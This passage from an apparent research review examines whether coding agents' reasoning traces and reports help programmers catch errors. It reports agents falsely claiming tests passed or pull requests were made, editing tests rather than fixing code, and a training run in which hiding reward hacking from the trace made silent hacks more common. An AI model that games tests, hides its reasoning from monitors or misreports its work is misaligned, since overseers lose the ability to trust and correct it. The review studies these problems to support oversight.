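The Army pilots were skilled at flying but new to the system they were supervising. Their thousands of flight hours presumably helped them divide attention between instruments, but didn't teach them when the system would take over the radio. A programmer with 20 years' experience who has just installed a coding agent is in much the same position.

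Programmers also differ in how well they know the codebase. An excellent programmer who joined last week can judge whether an edit is well written, but may not know whether the rounding rule really changed. Results from licensed operators may therefore apply best to people who maintain the code the agent is editing.

Direct comparisons of experts and novices are scarce. *Novices as models of expert operators* summarises nuclear studies in which students and professional operators used simulated control-room interfaces. The researchers used a method they call "equal but different", in which the tasks placed comparable mental demands on both groups. They conclude that students can stand in for operators when identifying workload-related safety concerns. This gives some support to the workload findings from student experiments, but the studies didn't test transparency, and the researchers left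 automation for future work. Students and operators could also notice different errors even when they find a task equally demanding.

Properly comparing how much experts and novices benefit takes many more participants than measuring the benefit for experts alone. Suppose 24 pilots are just enough to measure how much a display helps pilots. To measure the difference between pilots' and novices' gains with the same precision, researchers would need about 48 pilots and 48 novices, assuming that gains vary equally within each group. Licensed operators and qualified pilots are hard to recruit, which may be one reason so few teams have attempted the comparison.

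Even a large comparison of experts and novices could be misleading if experts already catch most errors. Suppose a display raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 75% among novices, and from 90% to 95% among experts. The novices gain 15 percentage points and the experts only five. But the number of errors missed falls by half among experts and by less than 40% among novices. If the remaining errors are serious, the display may be more valuable to the experts.

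The signallers' experience suggests that practice can partly replace a display. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so they rely on experience to decide when to step in. ARS had run parts of the British network for decades, which gave them plenty of time to learn how it behaved. A programmer may have only a few months with a coding agent before its developer replaces the underlying model, and some of what the programmer has learned about its mistakes may then no longer apply.

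## What reasoning do coding agents display, and does it reflect what drives their actions?

Programmers who use a coding agent built on a closed model usually see a summary of its reasoning, or none of it. Even the full text would be less reliable than the displays in the drone and ship experiments, because a language model's actions can depend on factors that its written reasoning omits.

### What programmers can see

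Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs it receives its full reasoning trace and decides how much of it to display. With a closed model, the company that provides it decides how much of the trace users see. OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 with a model-written summary in place of the raw trace, and Google switched its Gemini models to summaries in 2025.

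Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has shown less of its models' reasoning over time. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Under Anthropic's current rules for developers, set out in *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and recent models such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 omit even that unless the developer requests it. The developer also gets an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which their software sends back so that the model can continue where it left off. Some models may refuse if asked to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

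A beta setting returns only the short progress updates that some models write between actions. In Anthropic's example, the model has confirmed that a retry never refreshes an expired login token and is about to edit a named file to fix this. The programmer learns the finding and the next step, but not how the model confirmed the finding.

Claude Code also condenses the action log. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, it shows several calls to an outside service as one line by default, such as "Called slack 3 times", and a keyboard shortcut opens a more detailed transcript. The transcript shows the programmer more of what the agent did, but any reasoning in it is still a summary.

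Records of real work suggest that programmers often have very little reasoning to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* analysed 5,851 coding sessions, 83% of them from Claude Code. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, shorter than the one-line summary in the invoicing example. The recording tool may have missed some text that appeared on screen.

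### The companies' reasons and the programmers' objections

Anthropic encrypts the reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that such a model can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. Reasoning can also contain private information, which a shared transcript would expose. Leaving out the summary lets the final answer start to appear sooner. When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and its own ability to monitor the reasoning. Claude Code collapses the reasoning to save vertical space, according to *always show thinking*, an unofficial patch that reverses this.

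None of these reasons depends on whether seeing the reasoning helps programmers catch more errors. Saving space is the most closely related, because a shorter display may leave people more attention for the code. Companies' decisions to hide reasoning are therefore poor evidence that it is useless to programmers.

Some programmers object strongly to hidden reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output*, a Hacker News discussion, one commenter refuses to use models that hide it. The commenter worries that an attacker could plant instructions in the reasoning without the summary revealing them. The commenter also can't tell whether a model is going round in circles, which costs money because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning even when it returns no text. *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary*, the post under discussion, describes looking for the reasoning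 and finding only a 600-character signature. The post recommends knowing this before promising anyone an audit trail.

The audit objection is sound, since nobody can verify from a summary what the full trace contained. The worry about attackers is only partly right, because a summary could hide why the agent called a tool, but if the tool runs on the user's machine, the user's software carries out the call and can record it.

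Programmers have also complained about losing parts of the action log. After Claude Code stopped showing full file paths by default, a developer of the tool who posts as bcherny replied that verbose mode would restore them, while everyone else kept the condensed view. For the invoicing job, losing the paths may matter more than losing the reasoning, because the paths show whether the agent opened the file that defines the rounding rule. But these complaints come from people who cared enough to post, and the 195 reactions to the request that the patch cites are weak evidence of what most users want.

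### Why a trace differs from a planner's display

The drone display came directly from the quantities behind the recommendation, such as the eight minutes that the Recommender had added for a storm.

A language model has no comparable list of quantities to display. It computes its output through a vast number of numerical operations, few of which correspond to a reason that a programmer would recognise. The reasoning trace is also output, which the model generates word by word in the same way as the code.

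The trace can still affect what the agent does. The model uses the text it has already written as it continues, and Anthropic credits this for better performance on difficult tasks. If an agent can't total 40 invoice lines under two rounding rules without writing down the subtotals, those subtotals are part of the calculation, and an error in one will probably carry through to the answer. But if the model can decide to edit the test rather than the function without writing anything, the sentence that explains the decision may not have influenced it.

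OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two properties related to this problem: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

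A trace can leave out the real reason for an edit, and a summary of the trace can leave out more. Suppose a trace mentions the real reason 60% of the time, and the summary keeps 70% of those mentions. A programmer who reads only the summary then sees the real reason 42% of the time. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but which ideas are key depends on the reader's question. The summarizing model could omit "I haven't checked when the rounding rule changed" as an aside, even though the programmer needs that sentence most.

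### Hints that models use without mentioning

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers have to know what influenced the answer. So in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, 39%.

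This is good evidence that a trace can leave out a decisive influence, and that showing the full text doesn't solve the problem. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens in programming. A model can use a hint without any written working, but finding a bug usually takes several steps that build on each other. The models are also old. In the invoicing job, a similar case would be an agent that finds a comment giving the total as 107.49, copies that number into the test, and then writes a paragraph about rounding. The comment might be correct, but the programmer would want to know that the edit depends on it.

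The measurements on 2026 models mostly concern the conditions that make traces informative, rather than faithfulness. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their traces. OpenAI found this reassuring, presumably because a model that can't shape its trace on request is also less able to hide something in it. But in October, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its trace, and that Gemini models generally have more control than OpenAI's.

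Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. A technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps, could weaken these properties further. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a news report that OpenAI's Astra model uses it. If so, some of Astra's reasoning may never appear as text.

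Given these trends, a team can't assume that the traces of next year's agent will be as informative as those of the current one, though the trends don't show that traces have become misleading in everyday programming.

### Plans and reports compared with actions

Researchers can check an agent's plans and closing reports against its action log, though they can't easily check a trace against the model's internal calculation. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared plans and reports with action logs for sessions from 205 code repositories, covering nearly 356,000 actions.

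On average, the closing report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This figure is low partly because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I read the invoicing files" would count as one action even if the agent had read ten. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so even a perfect report of that length could cover only about 7% of the actions.

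In a second test, a language model read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log, such as reading, writing and running commands. Its average score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed actions. Someone who wants to know how the agent reached its result can't learn that from the report. But a short report may be adequate for a programmer, who rarely needs to know about every file the agent read.

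Incomplete reports also did not predict which code would need correction. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, but those that departed further from their plans were no more likely to need correction. This makes sense, because an agent that learns something from the code often should change its plan.

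The researchers also tested whether reports drift back towards the original plan when the agent has done something else. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types, then calculated

index = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

where |R| is the length of the report's sequence and LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the agent plans to read the function, edit the test and run the suite. It reads and edits but never runs anything, then reports having done all three. The report matches the plan on three steps out of three and the log on two out of three, so the index is 1/3. A positive value means that the report fits the plan better than it fits the work.

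The index had a median of zero, so reports did not generally fit the plan better. But it rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and the researchers conclude that reports drift towards plans the agent has abandoned.

Part of this correlation comes from how the index is calculated. The index can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log. This makes the correlation weaker evidence of drift than it appears. But the calculation doesn't fully explain the correlation, because in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, reports tended to fit the abandoned plan better than the log, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

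Individual cases are easier to interpret. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into the main codebase), but its log showed only that it had inspected an automated build and read some files.

Nobody knows how common such claims are. The study's automated check rated 35% of claims as unsupported, but it agreed poorly with a human coder, so the researchers draw no conclusion from that figure. The coder judged 99 of the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, and found support for 36 when the only options were "supported" and "unsupported". When "partial" was also an option, 77% of the judgements were "partial". Many of these claims may therefore be loose descriptions of real work rather than inventions.

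One alternative is to build the explanation from the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that breaks the user's goal into requirements and treats each as met only if it can cite a supporting log entry. Human evaluators and language models both judged the resulting explanations more faithful to the log than those from a model simply asked to explain it.

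The method also separates evidence returned by a tool from information the agent supplied itself. If the agent treats the change in the rounding rule as settled but only its own notes mention it, the method would label this "self grounded". The programmer needs this distinction, but Vineis and colleagues class the case as consistent with the evidence rather than as a mismatch. A programmer who didn't know what the label meant could easily take it as approval. Even an explanation that is faithful to the log can't establish why the model chose one action over another.

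### When training makes traces less candid

A developer who sees a model planning to cheat might want to penalise it for writing such plans. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. Suppose passing the tests by cheating earns a reward g, admitting the cheating in the reasoning trace subtracts p, and failing honestly earns nothing. Cheating openly then earns g − p, and cheating silently earns g. Training tends to strengthen whatever earns the most, so the penalty favours silent cheating over honest work.

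Google accidentally observed a similar effect in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as Cheng quotes it. During training, words related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning traces, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

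If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many hacks there were, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought the problem was shrinking quickly.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. This is only one comparison, but the result is what we would expect given the incentives.

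Training an agent on user ratings could unintentionally have a similar effect. Suppose an agent writes, "I'm not sure why this fails, so I'll change the test," and the programmer rates the session poorly. An agent trained on such ratings might learn to omit the sentence and still change the test. The Google run involved no user ratings, so this is an extrapolation, but it is a reasonable worry wherever a company shows customers the raw trace and trains the agent on their reactions.

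This is also a reason to show programmers a summary instead of the raw trace. A company that doesn't show the raw trace has less reason to polish it, and can make the summary shorter or friendlier without training the reasoning itself. Programmers lose detail, but company staff who can read the full trace may get a more candid one.

Training on traces could still prove worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that supervising the steps of a model's reasoning may improve safety, and that future research might favour this even if it makes traces harder to monitor. For a coding agent, that could mean rewarding it for checking a file's history before changing a test. The reward would be safer if it depended on a log showing that the agent had opened the history, since it is much easier for the agent to write that it checked than to check.

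### Which errors a trace can reveal

An incomplete trace can still be useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring traces misses some misbehaviour, but consider it promising enough to use alongside other safety methods. Even at the end of Google's run, the traces mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

Their argument concerns models that intend to misbehave. Programmers mostly face ordinary mistakes, and reading the trace may help more with those. An agent that wrongly believes the rounding rule changed has no incentive to hide this belief and will probably write it down, because its next steps depend on it.

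A trace's omissions are much less informative than its contents. Suppose an agent bases 10% of its edits on a guess, admits this in 40% of those cases, and never admits to a guess it didn't make. An admission then makes it certain that the edit rests on a guess, while the lack of one lowers the chance only from 10% to about 6%. Programmers can therefore act on doubts expressed in a trace, but should be only slightly reassured by their absence.

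The table applies this to several kinds of error.

| Error | In the invoicing job | What the trace can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong assumption | The agent thinks the new rounding rule covers every currency | Often the assumption itself, which the programmer can check |
| Wrong goal | The agent aims to make the test pass, whatever the correct total is | Often the goal, sometimes before any edit |
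| Abandoned doubt | The agent suspects a bug in the function, then drops the idea without checking | The doubt, if the text is complete, though a summary may leave it out |
| Missed evidence | The agent never opens the file that defines the rule | Little, unless the programmer notices the gap; the action log shows it directly |
| Unstated influence | The agent copies the total from a comment | Possibly nothing |
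| Slip in the edit | The agent intends the right change but edits the wrong test | Usually nothing, because the reasoning is correct; the code changes show the slip |
| Unsupported report | The agent reports a passing suite that it never ran | Not reliably; the action log shows whether it ran the tests |

The trace is most useful for the first three because they concern what the agent believes and intends, which the log shows only indirectly. The trace can also reveal them early. If the agent writes at the start that it will make the test pass by changing the expected total, the programmer can stop it before it edits ten other tests the same way. If the programmer has to wait for the code changes to see the mistake, the agent may already have built an hour of work on it.

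## Does reading a language model's reasoning help people find its errors?

Experiments so far have found little evidence that people who read a language model's reasoning catch more of its errors than people who see only its answer, although those who read the reasoning often trust the model more. But most participants weren't programmers, and several experiments compared different ways of displaying the reasoning instead of comparing reasoning with no reasoning.

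### Answers with and without the reasoning

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (*Explaining Too Much?*, 2026) gave 559 people recruited online ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult a model in a chat window at least once per problem before answering. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems that the models got right only half the time, so anyone who copied the model's answers would score about 5 out of 10.

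| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Comparing the summary with the answer alone is the cleanest test because both groups used the same model. The 95% confidence interval for the summary's effect is about −0.37 to 0.23 problems. If summaries help at all with this kind of task, the improvement is probably less than a quarter of a problem in ten. The summaries still raised trust in the model, which was wrong half the time.

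The lower scores with full traces are harder to interpret. GPT-5's full trace isn't available, so the researchers used a smaller open-weight model for this group. They matched the two models' accuracy on the chosen problems, but the smaller model's writing may have been less clear or its mistakes more plausible. The button was another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people a chance to think before they saw the model's answer. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the trace's length from those of the model and the button.

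All three groups overestimated their scores. The full-trace group did so the most, by 2.4 problems on average, because it scored lower than the other groups but gave nearly the same estimates.

The total score gives only a minimum for how many of the model's errors people caught. People could earn at most five points on the five problems the model got right, so any further points must have come from the five it got wrong. If the model answered as it had when the researchers selected the problems, people who saw only its answer solved at least 1.18 of those five on average, compared with at least 1.11 for the summary group and 0.46 for the full-trace group. The true numbers would be higher if people also rejected some correct answers. The full-trace group may therefore have missed more errors, rejected more correct answers, or both.

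Participants' comments suggest they used the reasoning in different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% said they relied on the model as their main source of answers, and 21% said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, 28% said they relied mainly on the model, and 29% said they worked out their own answer first. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the model to simplify it.

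In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted readers who could follow the explanations but couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table shows the results for the five groups of 25, with rough values of d′ and c calculated from the group averages.

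| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full trace accepted more of the correct answers and just as many of the wrong ones, the same pattern as in the drone experiments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call false trust, fell from 47% to 42%. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion fits the results for the one-sided argument better, since people who read it accepted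 more correct answers and slightly more wrong ones.

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point gap between this group and the people who saw only the answer is about one standard error. For the invoicing job, showing both sides would mean that the agent also argues that the function has a bug, so the programmer would at least know what else to check.

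One result suggests how skilled readers might differ. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to work it out, or couldn't solve it.

| Share of judgements that were right | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew the answer | 80% | 64% | 79% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47% | 62% | 52% |
| Couldn't solve it | 47% | 59% | 57% |

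The full trace seems to have helped people who didn't know the answer and hindered those who did, which is consistent with the expertise reversal effect. However, the problems were meant to be too hard for these participants, so the top row probably rests on very few judgements. Some people may also have wrongly thought they knew the answer. The result is a reason to test experts separately, but not to assume that traces harm them.

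How helpful participants found the trace was also a poor guide to its value. When they found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were right. Perhaps the model wrote more confusing traces for problems it got wrong. If so, a programmer who can't follow an agent's reasoning should treat that as a warning rather than blame their own lack of knowledge.

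### Finding the faulty step

In other experiments, researchers plant an error in the reasoning and ask readers to find it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* with 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. The tasks involved arithmetic, factual questions and logic. They presented each problem in six formats, some with one planted error and some without. A false alarm here means reporting an error in correct reasoning.

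| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms | Preferred overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, with an agreement score | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

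Readers liked the plan best but located far fewer errors with it than with plain steps. This matters for coding agents, which often present a plan before they start work. A plan can look well organised even when one of its steps is wrong. Lim and colleagues also point out that people most often chose subproblems as the best format for locating errors, even though it produced the most false alarms. Their choice was more reasonable than the false alarms alone suggest, because subproblems had the second-best rate for locating errors.

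These percentages come from small numbers. The false alarm rates for plain steps and subproblems are consistent with two and five false alarms in groups of about 25. Each person also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could find an error by comparing a flawed version with a correct one, whereas a programmer doesn't get six accounts of the same edit. The researchers acknowledge that the direct answer isn't a proper control, because it has no steps in which to locate an error.

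Missing steps may be harder to notice than wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that readers detected few errors of omission, and suggests that this may be partly because people fill in unstated premises themselves, as they do in ordinary arguments. If an agent writes that the test expects 107.50 and therefore predates the new rounding rule, a programmer might assume that the agent looked up when the rule changed. Experienced programmers could be especially prone to this, because they know what the missing step should be.

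*Critical or Compliant?* also found that readers who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as readers of sound reasoning did, while those who spotted one trusted the model much less. People's trust therefore reflected only the errors they had noticed.

Some studies of reasoning traces don't measure error detection. *ReTrace* (2025) compared three displays of a trace using tasks such as summarising the model's strategy or naming the step at which it became confident in its answer. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports four studies of how interpretable people find traces.

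### Reviewing an agent's finished work

People overseeing an agent have to check its actions as well as its reasoning, so they can overlook more. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, and the third used only new participants.

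In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene as the agent worked. The ordinary display listed each action, with summaries, screenshots and the agent's explanations. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the correct answer.

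Another participant added side dishes to a pizza order, read in the agent's log that the cart held three items, and believed it without checking the cart. The browser showed only two. Similarly, a programmer who reads that all tests pass can check the claim by looking at the test output.

The second study tried three ways of condensing the trace: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong outputs with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, because the researchers used different tasks for each design, with only two wrong outputs per design. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong output, they most often said that the process looked reasonable,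 but a reasonable process can still end in the wrong price or an edit to the wrong test.

The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that added requirements and assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Participants judged eight finished runs, four with each display, and half of the outputs were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one. The paper doesn't report the counts in the table below, but they follow from its averages.

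| | Ordinary display | Requirements and assumptions added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display therefore didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from people accepting two more correct outputs. They did catch errors somewhat faster, but they were more confident when they missed one. That extra confidence could keep a programmer from running another test or asking a colleague about an edit.

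Green ticks may explain some of the confidence. The researchers annotated the runs by hand but followed the agent's account, so they ticked a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as complete. A working system that relied on the agent's account would have the same problem. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to judge, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

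With only 24 wrong outputs per display, the study could easily have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Because both displays included the trace, the study can't show whether people would have caught fewer errors without it.

### Code with silent defects

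The study closest to the invoicing job varied the agent's mistakes rather than its display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues analysed the work of 36 people who used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and in the other two had a silent defect that passed the automated checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

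Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, but a comment pointed out the problem and they couldn't move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it. The researchers tracked how close participants came to running a test that would expose the error.

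| Stage reached | Tasks (out of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. Nearly everyone checked something, but many of the checks were too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

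These figures suggest that a display could help most by showing people evidence that reveals defects. Participants fixed 74% of the defects for which they had produced such evidence. If a display showed it to everyone and they used it equally well, they would fix about 53 of the 71 defects instead of 28. That estimate is probably optimistic, because people who found the evidence themselves were likely to understand it better. A reasoning trace could supply some of this evidence. If the agent had written that refunds don't affect the balance, an attentive reader could have compared this with the task description. But Dissanayake and colleagues didn't test this, and a trace that never mentioned refunds wouldn't have helped.

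Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough, because participants rated their own skill and only six were beginners and seven advanced. People who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at catching the defects than those who did so less often. The results still support treating skill in the task separately from practice with agents. They also suggest that skill alone isn't enough, since the advanced programmers missed more than two in five defects.

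The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements to see whether they could reveal careful checking. Overall, participants' eyes rested on fewer points per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect (147) than in tasks where they didn't (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, the rate was higher in the task where they fixed it. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the tasks where they caught it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so it isn't clear how much of it was careful reading.

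Learning that the agent makes mistakes may also help. After three tasks, participants saw whether their solutions had been correct. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks more often produced evidence of the defect. Practice could explain some of the improvement. The effect of a visible failure is less certain. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This difference may be due to chance, because those 11 cases came from only six people and participants overall caught about the same share of silent defects before and after the visible failures.

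### Answering questions about a trace

*From Watching to Steering* reports the most favourable result for a display of a coding agent's work. It presents VibeTrace, which draws an agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a real session. They saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as ordinary terminal logs. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the logs.

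This large improvement is good evidence that the diagram makes a run easier to follow, but much weaker evidence that programmers would catch more errors with it. The researchers had already chosen a relevant part of the session and written a question about it, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. At work, nobody tells programmers that there is an error or where in the run to look, and most runs may contain nothing important to find.

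Suppose a programmer looks at the relevant part of the trace in 30% of the runs that contain an error, and then understands it as often as these participants answered correctly. The diagram would raise the share of errors caught from about 23% to 29%. If the diagram also prompted the programmer to look twice as often, the share would rise to 57%. The experiment measured only how well people understood what they were shown, so it can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

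The red markers are most useful when the software can detect the failure. In one example from the paper, a user asked an agent to compare two interface designs and saw three red markers. One marked a harmless search limit, and the other two appeared because the agent lacked permission to write files. Working this out from ordinary logs would have taken longer. But nothing turns red in the invoicing job, because the agent reads the files, edits the wrong test and gets a passing result without any action failing.

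Eight expert users also tried VibeTrace on two coding tasks set by the researchers. Six spent most of their time in the diagram, judging by their cursor movements, and the group rated the system's usability at 86 out of 100 on average. These results show that experts were willing to use the diagram, but they don't measure how many errors the experts caught with it.

### The missing experiment

The table compares the main studies on the features that matter most here.

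| Task | People who saw no reasoning? | Readers | Measured errors caught? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law school problems | Yes | 559 people recruited online | Only as part of the total score |
| Engineering entrance exam | Yes | 125 high-school graduates | Yes |
| Six formats of reasoning | Direct answers, but not a proper control | 50 people recruited in university classes | Yes, with planted errors |
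| Web agent, final study | No | 12 technology employees | Yes |
| Silent defects in Python | Not applicable, since the display didn't vary | 36 people, mostly intermediate programmers | Yes |
| Questions about coding runs | No | 20 people with coding-agent experience | No, only answers to set questions |

None of these studies combines all three features. There doesn't seem to be a published trial in which researchers showed a coding agent's reasoning trace to some professional programmers, hid it from others, and counted the errors each group caught.

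*AgentStepper* (2026) used similar material for a different purpose. Participants answered 14 questions about a coding agent's run and looked for bugs in the programs that control two other agents. They were therefore debugging agents rather than judging the code that agents wrote, and they knew there was a bug to find. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) measures the right outcome, whether the record of an agent's work helps a reviewer find defects in the code, but its reviewer is another AI. It cites an analysis in which 10.7% of a set of successful runs involved poor practice, such as blind retries or missing verification. The record of a run can therefore contain warnings that a passing result doesn't show, though a person who has to read the whole record may still miss them.

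A proper trial would give every programmer the same code changes, test results and action log, but show the trace to only half of them. Suppose programmers catch 40% of flawed edits without the trace and 55% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 reviews of flawed edits in each group, and more if some programmers are consistently better than others. If only one edit in ten is flawed, as it might be with a good agent, each group would need about 1,700 reviews in total, which at ten minutes each would take professional programmers about 280 hours.

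Researchers could cut the cost by including more flawed edits, but the programmers would soon learn to expect them, and people who expect errors probably look harder. A company that makes a coding agent could collect thousands of ordinary reviews by hiding the trace from some customers, but it would still have to find out which accepted edits were wrong.

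## How do experienced programmers supervise coding agents in practice?

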